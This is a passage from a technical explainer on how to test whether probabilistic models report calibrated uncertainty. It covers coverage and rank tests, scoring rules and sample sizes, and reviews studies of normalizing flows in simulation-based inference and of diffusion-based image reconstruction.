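TARP can also fail to distinguish bias from overconfidence. If a model's samples are always too high, few of them are closer than the truth is to a reference point far below, and most are closer than the truth is to one far above. With reference points on both sides, these shares pile up near 0 and near 1, as they do for an overconfident model. A histogram of ranks for each parameter would separate the two faults.

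### Tests for a single observation

All the tests so far average over many observations, but the radiologist has to judge one scan. She can't test the model on that scan because its correct label is unknown, though she can estimate how well the model performs on similar scans.

A local coverage test uses regression to estimate coverage at a particular observation. The tester runs the ordinary coverage test and records a 1 for each case where the region contained the truth and a 0 for each case where it did not. The tester then trains a second model to predict this number from the observation. Its prediction for the new scan estimates the coverage there, which should be 90% for a 90% region.

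*Simulation-Based Inference* describes an alternative called the local classifier two-sample test. The tester pairs each simulated observation once with its true parameter values and once with a sample from the model, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart. If the model's posterior is correct, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its output should be 0.5 for any observation. Departures from 0.5 show which values the model samples too often or too rarely.

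Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2022), in *Validation Diagnostics for SBI algorithms based on Normalizing Flows*, test a conditional flow by running it backwards from the true parameter values, a check specific to flows. If the flow is correct, the resulting coordinates follow independent standard normal distributions, whatever the observation. Each coordinate mixes several parameters, so testing it can catch some errors in how they relate. They tried this on a flow that infers four parameters of a simulated brain signal, using 10,000 test cases. Even averaged over all observations, their test rejected the flow, while simulation-based calibration of the four parameters detected no problem. The local version of the test, which checks individual observations, showed that the flow did well for signals with a medium amplifier gain and poorly at either extreme. They had not yet worked out how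 to test whether the coordinates are independent, which a full guarantee requires.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts simulation-based calibration to check the inference conditional on the observed data. The original method checks it across all the data that the prior makes plausible, much of which may look nothing like the observed data.

Local tests take a lot of computation and can be wrong. Linhart and colleagues' method needs a separate regression for each combination of four coordinates and 100 probability levels, 400 in all, and its results varied widely between repetitions. In a neuroscience example in *Simulation-Based Inference*, the global tests used 300 simulations and the local classifier used 20,000. A poorly trained classifier may output 0.5 everywhere because it has learned nothing, so a tester should first confirm that the classifier can detect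 a deliberately planted fault.

### Scoring the probability of an answer

A language model sometimes gives a probability that its answer to a question is correct. The answer is either correct or not, so a region of plausible values is of little use. The tester collects questions with known answers, marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong, and compares the marks with the probabilities the model gave. The same method applies to a model that gives the probability that a scan contains a lesion.

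A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by stated probability and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the average stated probability. If the model is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. If a model assigns a probability of about 90% to 60 answers and 45 are correct, the point for that bin is at 75%, well below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident there.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number:

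ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. The result depends heavily on the bins. Take a perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins. Chance alone moves the share correct in each bin away from its expected value, and since the formula uses absolute differences, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. The model's expected calibration error will average about 0.07. With 20 bins it rises to about 0.10, and with 2,000 answers in ten bins it falls to about 0.02. Comparing two models by this number makes sense only with the same bins and the same number of answers.

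Wide bins have the opposite problem, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a stated probability of 81% and are correct 89% of the time, while the other half have a stated probability of 89% and are correct 81% of the time. The average stated probability and the accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error, although every stated probability is off by eight points and the less reliable answers have the higher one.

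The Brier score and the log score don't need bins. For an answer with stated probability p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong. The log score is −log p if it is right and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong. Lower is better for both, and both are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is π, the expected Brier score is

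(p − π)² + π(1 − π)

and only the first term depends on what the forecaster states. For answers that are right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 and stating 99% gives 0.29. The expected log score rises from 0.61 to 1.39. Stating 100% costs only 0.30 on the Brier scale, but a single wrong answer then makes the log score infinite. The log score is therefore the more suitable of the two when a confident error could do great harm, though a handful of such errors can dominate the average.

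Both scores reward sharpness as well as calibration. A model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. Another model may split the same questions into two equal groups and get 95% of one group and 45% of the other right. If it states those probabilities, it is also calibrated, but it has a far better Brier score of about 0.15. If it exaggerates and states 99% and 35%, it is no longer calibrated, but its score is still about 0.15. A good score therefore doesn't establish calibration, and it has to be reported with the reliability diagram.

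### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model's 90% regions contain the truth in 164 of 200 test cases, or 82%. For a calibrated model, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the result is 3.8 standard errors below 90%. A calibrated model would do this badly about once in 2,600 such tests. If the result is 41 of 50, the coverage is still 82%, but the standard error is 4.2 points and the shortfall is only 1.9 standard errors, which a calibrated model would match or exceed in about 6% of such tests.

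The table shows roughly how many cases a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fault in 90% regions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| True coverage of the 90% regions | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 40 |
| 82% | 130 |
| 85% | 320 |
| 88% | 1,900 |

These numbers assume independent cases, but image slices from the same patient are not independent. If 200 slices come from 20 patients, and slices from the same patient always succeed or fail together, there are effectively 20 cases, and a coverage of 82% is only 1.2 standard errors below the nominal level.

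*Simulation-Based Inference* states that the coverage and rank tests typically need 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, although its own neuroscience example used 300. Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *OneFlowSBI*, used 1,000 cases for each of ten benchmark tasks. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, used 400 for each of four settings and reported that a TARP curve had to depart from the diagonal by about 0.068 to count as a failure at the 5% level. The standard formula for the largest gap between two cumulative curves, 1.36/√N, gives the same threshold for 400 cases, 0.096 for 200 and 0.043 for 1,000.

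The number of cases needed also depends on the test. For the model that reports 0.7 instead of 1, the largest gap in the expected-coverage curve is 0.17, because coverage at the 76% level is only 59%. The largest gap in the cumulative curve of the ranks is half that, because the surplus of extreme ranks is split between the two ends. By the same formula, the coverage curve reaches the failure threshold with about 63 cases, and the rank curve with about 250. The rank test would detect a slope in the histogram more easily than this surplus at both ends.

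With enough cases, any real model will fail a calibration test, so testers have to decide beforehand how large an error is tolerable. *Testing, not presuming, adequacy* reports one parameter as overconfident, with 95% intervals that contained the truth only 86% of the time. It labels three others "well calibrated", with average coverage of 92% or 93%, even though the rank test rejected each of them in two of the four settings. That tolerance may be reasonable for a study of social networks, but a 95% interval that misses the truth 8% of the time could be unacceptable in a clinic.

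Calibration tests can also disagree. *VROOM-SBI* (2026), which infers properties of radio sources, reports that most parameters failed simulation-based calibration, including some in posteriors whose TARP curves closely followed the diagonal with 500 cases. The paper then relies mainly on TARP because it tests the parameters jointly. This is a weak reason to set the failures aside, because a jointly correct posterior is also correct for each parameter. The failures may be too small to matter, but showing that requires reporting their size.

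### How a bad model passes

A model that ignores the observation and always returns the prior is calibrated but useless, like the climatological forecaster. Its samples and the truth come from the same distribution, so its ranks are uniform, its regions have the stated coverage, and it passes TARP when the reference points are drawn from the prior.

Modrák and colleagues show that simulation-based calibration can catch this model if the quantity being ranked depends on the observation as well as on the hidden content. They recommend ranking by the probability of the observation given the hidden content. In Talts and colleagues' example with the hidden number μ, this amounts to ranking the truth and the samples by how close they are to the instrument's reading. The true μ produced the reading, so it is closer than a random draw from the prior about 70% of the time. It would be closer than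 a sample from the correct posterior exactly half the time. The same idea works for TARP if the tester places the reference point at the reading instead of drawing it at random.

Hermans and colleagues suggest reporting the expected information gain alongside coverage. This is the average of log p(hidden | observed) − log p(hidden) over test cases, evaluated at the true hidden value. It is zero for a model that returns the prior and 0.35 nats for the correct posterior in the example with μ. It is the same in any coordinates because it averages the log-ratio of two densities.

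Errors can also cancel across inputs. Suppose a model's 90% regions contain the truth for 80% of patients who moved during the scan and 100% of those who lay still. If the groups are the same size, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Splitting a test set of 200 patients into these two groups would expose the error, because 80 out of 100 is 3.3 standard errors below the expected 90. But the tester has to think of the right split, and trying 20 splits at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average even for a perfectly calibrated model. Choosing the groups in advance, on medical grounds, avoids most of this problem. A local test searches automatically for groups with the wrong coverage but needs far more cases.

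Alokda and colleagues recently found evidence that a model can pass the standard tests and still get individual posteriors wrong. They trained a neural network to infer one parameter of the early universe, checked it with simulation-based calibration and TARP, and compared its posteriors with those of a conventional calculation on 1,000 further simulations. With the simplest summary of the data, the two methods agreed closely on the posterior mean, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation for the standard deviation was only 0.48, so the network often gave a wide posterior where the calculation gave a narrow one, or the reverse, although most of the differences were below 25%. With a richer summary, the network's posteriors were often too wide. The conventional calculation is also an approximation, and its assumptions held up well only for the simplest summary, so the evidence is strongest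 for that summary. All 1,000 simulations also used the same true parameter value, and even a correct posterior need not have its stated coverage at a single value. The two methods should still agree, because both estimate the same posterior from the same data.

One version of the network had also been tuned using the results of the two calibration tests. A model adjusted until it passes a test will tend to pass that test again, so only new cases, preferably with a different test, can show whether the adjustment improved its uncertainty estimates in general.

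The most serious false pass occurs when the tester draws the true values from the model's own prior and simulates the observations with its own forward model. Talts and colleagues state that their procedure checks only the computation and does not guarantee that the assumed model is rich enough to capture the truth. In the example with μ, a program that computes the posterior perfectly will pass every test in which μ comes from a standard bell curve. If the real values of μ centre on 1.5 instead of 0, the program's 90% intervals contain the truth only 72% of the time. If the prior is right but the instrument's noise has twice the assumed standard deviation, they contain it 70% of the time. More simulations from the same prior and forward model would not reveal either fault. To detect such faults, the tester needs real cases with known answers, from the same scanners and kinds of patients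 for which the model will be used.

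## What tests found for hidden parameters inferred with flows

Scientists can often simulate a process but cannot work backwards from a measurement to its causes. An epidemiologist can simulate an outbreak for any infection rate, but the simulation involves so many random steps that there is no practical formula for the probability of the observed outbreak given the rate. Simulation-based inference does not need such a formula. The researcher draws parameter values from a prior, runs the simulator for each, and trains a conditional flow on the pairs of parameters and simulated data. Given a real observation, the flow returns a posterior for the parameters behind it. The simulator can also generate new cases with known parameters, so researchers can test the flow's calibration thoroughly.

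Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, infers the strength of gravity and a feather's drag coefficient from the time the feather takes to fall from three different heights. Strong gravity with high drag gives much the same times as weak gravity with low drag, so many pairs of values remain plausible. Delaunoy trained four kinds of network, one of them a flow, on the same 10,000 simulations. Their posteriors looked reasonable when he plotted them against the true values of some test cases, but simulation-based calibration with 1,000 new cases rejected three of the four at the 1% level. The flow did worst, with ranks so uneven that a calibrated model would produce them about three times in 100,000 tests. This number doesn't measure the size of the flow's error, which wasn't visible in the plots.

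### Why few simulations lead to overconfidence

Training maximises the average of log q(true parameters | data) over the simulated pairs, where q is the flow's density. With unlimited simulations this would discourage overconfidence, because the flow is penalised very heavily when it gives a true value almost no density. With few simulations, the flow can overfit its training pairs. The centre of each posterior then moves towards the true value it was trained on, and the spread shrinks to match the small remaining errors, which makes it too narrow for new cases, where the errors are larger.

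A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the correct posterior is a bell curve with variance 1, centred on a weighted sum of 50 observed numbers. A researcher knows this form and estimates the 50 weights and the variance by maximum likelihood from n simulations. If the observed numbers are independent and follow bell curves, then on average

fitted variance = 1 − 50/n

squared error on a new case = 1 + 50/(n − 51)

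With 100 simulations, the model outputs a variance of 0.5, but its squared error averages 2.02, and its 90% intervals contain the true value in only about 59% of new cases. With 1,000 simulations, the variance is 0.95, the average squared error is 1.05, and the intervals contain the true value in 88% of new cases.

A neural network has far more than 50 weights, but developers usually prevent the worst overfitting by stopping training when the loss on held-out simulations stops improving. Delaunoy explains that a problem remains because many different networks fit a small training set equally well but disagree about new observations. A single network's posterior does not include this disagreement.

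### Every method was overconfident somewhere

A study by Hermans and colleagues made overconfidence a central concern of the field. It used seven simulators, ranging from a toy problem to a real problem in astronomy.

| Simulator | Hidden parameters | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | Two of the numbers that define a bell curve in the plane | Four points drawn from it |
| Particle collisions | Fermi's constant | Angles of the outgoing particles |
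| Epidemic on a grid | Infection and recovery rates | A snapshot of the grid |
| Queue | Three numbers governing arrivals and service | Summary of the times between departures |
| Predators and prey | Two rates for the predators | Both populations over time |
| Stream of stars | Mass of the dark matter particle | Density of stars along the stream |
| Gravitational waves | Masses of two colliding black holes | Signal at two detectors |

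The tests compared seven algorithms. Two learn to handle any observation: the conditional flow and a classifier that separates matching from mismatched pairs of parameters and data. Three sequential methods focus on one observation, using each round's posterior to choose the parameter values for the next round of simulations. The last two are forms of approximate Bayesian computation, an older approach that keeps the parameter values whose simulated data lie close to the observation.

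Training budgets ran from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. The researchers measured coverage on at least 5,000 new cases for the flow and the classifier. The other five methods produce a posterior for one observation at a time, so the researchers had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 observations. This took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for the flow or the classifier. The researchers did not do this for the two astronomy simulators because it would have taken too much computation.

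Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but a large simulation budget did not guarantee adequate coverage. It also tended to be worse for methods that handle one observation at a time, including sequential methods, which were designed to save simulations. Hermans and colleagues suggest this is because when an early round of a sequential method wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds run too few simulations there to correct the error.

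These results show that the choice of algorithm doesn't guarantee good coverage. Many combinations of method, problem and budget had adequate coverage, so the results don't show that a typical posterior is badly wrong. The researchers inferred at most three parameters at once and expected similar or worse behaviour with more.

### Averaging several networks

Hermans and colleagues also trained five flows or five classifiers on the same simulations, from different random starting points, and averaged their posteriors. These ensembles consistently had higher coverage than their members did on average, and larger ensembles had even higher coverage.

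This is because averaging the posteriors adds the disagreement between networks to the stated uncertainty. The variance of the averaged posterior is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means. If each network's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.7 and their means have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ensemble's standard deviation is √(0.49 + 0.25), or 0.86. But networks trained on the same simulations can also make the same mistakes, which don't increase the variance of the means, and some of the ensembles remained overconfident.

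Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always raise coverage. A standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct simulations, and the researchers suspect the smaller effective training set cancelled the benefit.

A Bayesian neural network extends the idea by averaging over all settings of the network's weights. Settings count for more if they fit the simulations well and are more probable under a prior over the weights. Delaunoy shows that the usual bell-curve prior can be miscalibrated even before training. He tuned the prior so that the untrained average returns the simulator's own prior, which is calibrated, and reports less overconfidence than similar methods when simulations are scarce. Ray (2025), in *Emulating compact binary population synthesis simulations with uncertainty quantification and model comparison*, applied Bayesian flows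 to simulated populations of merging black holes and reports that they outperformed ensembles of flows on sparse training sets. The test held out only one of 20 populations, so it is limited evidence for other problems.

### The cost of preferring wide regions

Hermans and colleagues consider overconfidence the worse error for science, so they argue that inference methods should be conservative even when inaccurate. Failing to exclude a false value only leaves open a question that later data may settle.

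The information gain that they recommend reporting alongside coverage also penalizes a posterior that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. In the earlier example with the hidden number μ, the correct posterior gains 0.35 nats over the prior. A model that halves the correct standard deviation scores −0.46 nats, which is worse than reporting the prior. A model that doubles it gains 0.03 nats, less than a tenth of the information in the measurement.

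Preferring conservative errors therefore has a drawback, and the case for it depends on how people use the posterior. A physicist who cannot yet exclude a value can usually wait for more data, but in a clinic a wide region may lead to another scan or an operation, either of which can harm the patient. When Delaunoy finished his thesis, he wrote that scientists were not using any of the methods proposed for making inference more conservative, including his own training penalty.

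### Newer flows and larger problems

Nautival and colleagues tested OneFlowSBI, a network that learns the joint distribution of parameters and data, so researchers can use one model to answer many questions about a simulator. It is a continuous flow, which turns random noise into a sample by moving it along a learned path. With 30,000 training simulations per task, the coverage of its posteriors was close to nominal on eight of ten standard tasks and slightly too low on a ninth.

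On the tenth task the flow was clearly overconfident. Of the 100 numbers in the observation, 92 are pure noise with frequent extreme values. A flow trained only for the posterior can learn to ignore this noise, but OneFlowSBI also has to learn to generate it, which Nautival and colleagues think is the main cause of the overconfidence. Running the same coverage test on a posterior-only flow would test this explanation. Real instruments also record a lot of irrelevant data, so good results on clean benchmarks may not carry over to them.

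The eight good results also warrant some caution. Each task came with reference posteriors for ten observations, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell the flow's samples from the reference samples. The classifier was 80% accurate on an epidemic model and 72% accurate on the predator–prey model, where 50% would mean it could not tell the two sets apart. Coverage on both tasks was close to nominal, but the coverage test could miss such errors because it checked one parameter at a time and averaged over many observations.

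A larger experiment simulated a wave travelling along a channel 1,000 km long. The flow inferred the water depth at 100 positions from 20,200 noisy measurements, or from only the first few hours of them. Its uncertainty stayed close to the prior's at positions the wave had not reached and fell once the wave had passed, as it should. Over 100 test cases, its 50% and 90% intervals contained the true depth about as often as they should for the shortest and longest records, and too often for records of intermediate length. A competing diffusion model was overconfident on the partial records.

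A flow can be well calibrated for the quantity of interest even if it is not for other parameters. The Solar System's acceleration makes quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, appear to drift across the sky by about five millionths of an arcsecond a year. Nguyen and Murray (2026), in *Observing the peculiar acceleration of our Solar System with quasar proper motions*, trained a flow on about 100,000 simulated skies to infer this acceleration. The flow also inferred nuisance parameters, which matter only because they affect the data. Some of these describe noise correlated across large areas of the sky.

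In 500 test simulations, the coverage of the three acceleration components followed the diagonal closely, but the coverage of the noise parameters departed from it significantly. Nguyen and Murray attribute this to the data containing almost no information about the noise parameters, which leaves the posteriors for these parameters nearly as broad as the prior. That can't be the whole explanation, because a flow that returned the prior would pass the test. The flow may have described the edges of the prior's range badly. This is a known weakness of flows, and Nguyen and Murray tried to limit it by testing only the inner 90% of the range.

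Their argument that the failure doesn't invalidate the acceleration estimate is stronger, because the test of the acceleration already includes the effect of any errors in the noise parameters. But that test covers only the acceleration, so anyone who wanted to use the noise estimates would need a better flow.

### When the simulator is wrong

All these coverage tests draw their cases from the simulator that produced the training data, so they cannot detect misspecification, a mismatch between the simulator and reality. Hermans and colleagues state that they assume no such mismatch.

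Correlated noise is easy to leave out of a simulator, and the effect can be large. Suppose a researcher averages 100 measurements whose errors have standard deviation 1, and the simulator treats the errors as independent, which gives the average a standard deviation of 0.10. If every pair of errors actually has a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average is (1 + 99 × 0.05)/100, so its standard deviation is 0.24. The 90% intervals based on the simulator then contain the true value only half the time.

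Nguyen and Murray found correlated noise of this kind in the quasar data and compared simulators with and without it. Adding the noise made the credible intervals for the acceleration about 1.5 times as wide when they used the whole sky, and four to five times as wide when they excluded the area within 20 or 30 degrees of the plane of the Milky Way, where stars can contaminate the sample. In one of their two catalogues, with the 20-degree cut, the evidence that the acceleration differs from zero fell from 12.0 to 3.8 standard deviations. They conclude that earlier uncertainty estimates were optimistic. No one knows the true acceleration, so the wider intervals could also be wrong, but they account for a source of error visible in the data.

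It is unclear how much ensembles help when the simulator is wrong. Delaunoy cites experiments by Cannon and colleagues in which misspecification produced overconfident posteriors and ensembles reduced the overconfidence. But an ensemble can only widen the posterior where its members differ, and they may all share the same error if they are trained on the same false assumption.

### Detecting a wrong simulator

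One way to look for misspecification is to check whether the real data would be unusual among the simulated data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma, 2025) tried this with three sets of simulated universes, Astrid, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. They differ in how they model processes too small to simulate directly, such as the effects of exploding stars and black holes on the surrounding gas. The researchers trained on Astrid and treated the other two as if they were real observations.

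The method has three steps:

1. A network compresses each map of matter or gas, 256 by 256 pixels in size, into 40 numbers chosen to be informative about the parameters.
2. A flow learns the density of these 40 numbers in the Astrid training maps.
3. The flow computes the density of each new map's 40 numbers, and the researcher ranks it against the densities of Astrid maps.

If the new maps resemble Astrid's, their average percentile should be about 50. The researchers repeated the comparison with different amounts of smoothing to find the scales at which the simulators differ. For maps of all matter, SIMBA's average percentile fell from above 50 with heavy smoothing to about 20 when the maps kept their fine detail, while IllustrisTNG's fell only to about 45. For maps of gas, both fell below 20.

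They then checked whether the posteriors for two cosmological parameters had become less reliable, using the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, which is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 0.5. The area rose from below 0.05 with heavy smoothing to about 0.1 for fine matter maps and 0.15–0.25 for fine gas maps. If the posteriors were bell curves whose only fault was being too narrow, an area of 0.1 would mean the 90% regions contain the truth 78% of the time, and an area of 0.25 would mean 54%.

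As the maps gained detail, they looked more unusual and the posteriors became less accurate, but how unusual the maps looked did not predict the size of the error. For gas, the IllustrisTNG maps looked less unusual than the SIMBA maps, yet their posteriors were considerably worse. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues also point out that the method can miss a harmful fault completely. If the missing physics changes the data in the same way as a change in one of the parameters, the observation looks normal and the flow returns the wrong parameter value.

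The percentiles are also averages over 405 maps per set, from 27 simulated universes. An average of 20 over that many maps is strong evidence of a difference, but a single map at 20 is not, because one in five of Astrid's own maps ranks at 20 or below. A hospital could use a comparison like this to check a few hundred scans from a new machine, but a percentile of 20 for one patient's scan would mean very little.

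## Whether samples of reconstructed images cover the truth

Most of the flows above inferred a few numbers, but a reconstructed scan for a radiologist contains about a hundred thousand. Many recent reconstruction methods use a diffusion model. Their samples are varied and realistic, but the variation among them often differs greatly from the true uncertainty.

### How a measurement steers a diffusion model

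A diffusion model removes noise step by step, starting from pure noise. If x₀ is a clean image, its noisy version at step t is

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t n

where n is Gaussian noise and α_t² + σ_t² = 1. At the noisiest step σ_t is close to 1, so almost nothing remains of the image. Training teaches a network, the denoiser, to estimate E[x₀ | x_t], the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t. This estimate also gives the score, which is the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest:

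∇ log p(x_t) = (α_t E[x₀ | x_t] − x_t) / σ_t²

Following the score and adding some fresh noise at each step produces an image that resembles the training data. To produce one that also agrees with a blurred or partial measurement y, the sampler needs the score of the posterior. Bayes' rule splits it into two terms:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The denoiser supplies the first term, and the second pulls the image towards agreement with the measurement. This approach, diffusion posterior sampling, lets developers use one trained network with any scanner or blur by changing only the second term. The alternative is to train a network on pairs of images and measurements, as Wen and colleagues did with their flow. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) point out in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* that networks trained on pairs typically get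 worse when the measurement conditions change.

The second term is the difficult one. The forward model gives p(y | x₀), the probability of the measurement given a clean image. For a noisy image, one has to average over every clean image that could lie behind it:

p(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | x_t) dx₀

This integral is intractable for real images, so each method approximates it. A popular approximation by Chung and colleagues replaces the average with p(y | x₀ = E[x₀ | x_t]), which treats the denoiser's estimate as if it were known to be the clean image.

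This distorts the spread of the samples, as an example with one hidden number shows. Suppose the number has a standard normal prior and an instrument measures it with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At the noisiest steps, x_t contains almost no information about the number, so the variance of the measurement given x_t is about 1.01. The approximation uses only the instrument's variance of 0.01, which makes the pull towards the measurement about 100 times too strong. With a perfect denoiser and very small steps, the final samples have a standard deviation of 0.071, compared with 0.0995 for the correct posterior. The samples are centred almost correctly, but their 90% intervals contain the truth only 76% of the time.

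Coverage is far lower when many numbers are considered together. With 64 independent numbers of this kind, a joint 90% region built from the samples contains the truth in only 0.7% of cases. This happens because the samples have half the correct variance, so they lie in a thin shell well inside the shell where the truth usually falls. In practice, developers tune the strength of the pull, which can reduce this error or make it worse.

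### Five methods on blurred photographs

In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) tested coverage on whole images. In each of 2,500 trials, they took a 96-by-96-pixel photograph, blurred it slightly, added noise, and gave the result to a reconstruction method. They checked whether the original photograph lay inside the method's credible region. The experiment took about 1,100 hours on graphics processors.

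The five methods differ mainly in their priors. The oldest favours smooth images, and total variation favours images with few differences between neighbouring pixels. A third method learned its prior from patches of photographs and has about 5,000 parameters. PnP-ULA uses a denoising network with 558,016 parameters to guide a long random search. DDRM is a diffusion method with 280 million parameters. The table gives accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio, where an increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold reduction in squared error.

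| Method | Accuracy | Coverage of 80% regions | Coverage of 90% regions | Coverage of 99% regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness prior | 30.1 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Total variation | 31.7 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small learned prior | 32.0 dB | 91.2% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| PnP-ULA | 33.0 dB | 89.6% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| DDRM | 43.0 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

DDRM was by far the most accurate method, but its regions almost never contained the true image. Thong and colleagues suggest that its developers optimised it for accuracy and speed at the expense of the rest of the posterior. They consider total variation more reliable for uncertainty, because it errs on the conservative side. (The accuracy figures may not be strictly comparable, since the classical priors worked on greyscale images and other methods on colour ones.)

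A coverage of 0% for a whole image can come from a small error in the stated uncertainty. A colour image of this size has 27,648 values. If their errors were independent, understating every standard deviation by 2% would lower the coverage of 90% regions to less than 0.1%, and overstating them by 2% would raise it to almost 100%. Real errors are correlated, which weakens the effect, but whole-image coverage still mostly shows whether the spread is too narrow or too wide, and very little about by how much. Total variation's 100% could come from regions that are slightly too wide or from regions so wide that they are useless.

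DDRM was also at a disadvantage because its regions were built from only 100 samples per image, while the other methods had at least 20,000. Each region is a ball around the average of the samples. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than a new draw would, and in 27,648 dimensions this small difference is enough to make the ball miss the truth too often. With independent errors and 100 samples, even an exact sampler's 90% regions would contain the truth only about 14% of the time, and its 99% regions roughly 40% of the time. DDRM's 0.9% is well below both figures, so too few samples cannot be the whole explanation.

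PnP-ULA is less well calibrated than the 90.7% suggests. As the stated probability rises from 80% to 99.9%, its coverage rises only from 89.6% to 94.7%, so the two match only near 90%. Its 99% regions miss the truth 6.9% of the time, about seven times as often as they should. This is probably because the method overstates the spread for about nine images in ten and understates it for most of the rest. In so many dimensions, an 80% region and a 99.9% region have almost the same radius, so an image usually falls inside both or outside both. A doctor who relied on the 90% figure would not know which patients were in the badly covered tenth.

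Thong and colleagues report that a bootstrap method by Tachella and Pereyra, which does not use a posterior, has more accurate coverage than any of the five. They also say their results agree closely with Tachella and Pereyra's comparisons on tomography and other linear problems, so the failures are probably not limited to deblurring.

### Signals with a known posterior

The tests on photographs don't show whether DDRM failed because its network models photographs imperfectly or because its steering is wrong. Zach and colleagues separated these causes by using artificial signals whose exact distribution they knew. Each signal is a sequence of 64 values, and the jumps from one value to the next are independent draws from a chosen distribution. They used six jump distributions, including a bell curve, several with frequent extreme values, and one in which some jumps are exactly zero.

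They posed four problems with 1,000 test signals for each distribution: removing noise, removing blur, filling in missing values, and reconstructing a signal from some of its frequencies, as in MRI. Gibbs sampling, a slow but accurate random search, supplied reference samples from the correct posterior. The 90% regions of these samples contained the truth in 86–92% of cases in all 24 combinations, which confirms that the test works.

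Three diffusion samplers did much worse: the method of Chung and colleagues, DiffPIR, and DPnP. DiffPIR adjusts the estimated clean signal to fit the measurement at each step, and DPnP alternates between drawing a clean signal and drawing one close to the measurement. For four of the six jump distributions, the coverage of the first two methods was at or near 0 in almost every case and never above 0.15, while DPnP's ranged from 0.06 to 0.58. For the other two distributions, which had exact zeros or the most extreme jumps, the coverage of all three ranged from 0.28 to 1.

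A method can reach a coverage of 1 in this test with very bad samples. Zach and colleagues compared the true signal with each method's samples by their density under the correct posterior. If the samples are extremely improbable, the true signal always has a higher density and counts as covered. A method that returned the same enormous number for every value would therefore score 1.

The average of the samples was often excellent, but its accuracy did not show whether the samples covered the truth. For blurred signals whose jumps followed a bell curve, the average from Chung and colleagues' method had a squared error only about 3% above the lowest achievable, yet the method's coverage was 0.00.

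### What an exact denoiser isolates

Zach and colleagues then replaced the learned denoiser with an exact one, which used Gibbs sampling to compute E[x₀ | x_t] at each of 1,000 steps. This removes the network's errors, so any remaining error must come from the approximate steering, the finite number of steps, or the choice of settings.

The exact denoiser made hardly any difference for the four distributions where coverage had been low. Coverage stayed at or near 0 for the first two methods and changed by at most 0.09 for DPnP, so a larger network or more training data would not have fixed the overconfidence. For signals with exact zeros, the exact denoiser lowered DPnP's coverage from 1.00 to between 0.31 and 0.41. The learned network had apparently pushed samples into improbable places, which hid the method's own overconfidence.

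One objection is that the researchers chose the samplers' settings to minimise the error of the average of ten samples, which favours a narrow spread. The average of ten exact posterior samples has an expected squared error 10% above the minimum, because the variation between samples does not fully cancel. A sampler that returned the posterior mean ten times would avoid this extra error. The researchers also tuned the settings only for the learned denoiser, and in one case a brief adjustment by hand reduced the error with the exact denoiser by almost 10 dB.

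The near-zero values therefore apply to the methods when tuned for accuracy, and other settings might give better coverage. But people usually do tune for accuracy, so poor coverage is a reasonable concern in practice. The one-number example also shows that the approximation of Chung and colleagues narrows the spread even without tuning. However, the signals are small and artificial, so the experiment does not show how large the error would be in a medical scan.

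### A detector with dead cells

In a more recent experiment, *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, Raj and Esha (2026) found good calibration when reconstructing missing data from a calorimeter, a detector that measures the energy of particles from colliding gold nuclei. When some of its cells stop working, physicists need to estimate the energy those cells would have recorded. Raj and Esha used a diffusion model that others had trained on about 600,000 simulated collisions. They blanked out an 8 by 8 square in each of 1,000 images of 24 by 64 cells, and drew 50 completions per image.

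The study compared four ways to steer the model. At every step, RePaint overwrites the known cells with their measured values, plus noise to match that step, and it repeats each step ten times so that the filled-in square fits its surroundings. DDNM puts the measured values into the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. DDRM, the method from the photograph test, uses a different update rule. The fourth method adds a gradient that penalises disagreement with the known cells.

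For each image, Raj and Esha divided the error in the square's average energy by the standard deviation of the samples. A calibrated method should give values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation close to 1. The last column shows the coverage of a 90% interval implied by their results, assuming the values follow a bell curve.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Approximate coverage of 90% intervals |
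|---|---|---|---|
| DDNM | 0.01 | 1.03 | 89% |
| RePaint | 0.01 | 1.09 | 87% |
| Gradient guidance | 0.11 | 1.21 | 82% |
| DDRM | −0.36 | 1.24 | 80% |

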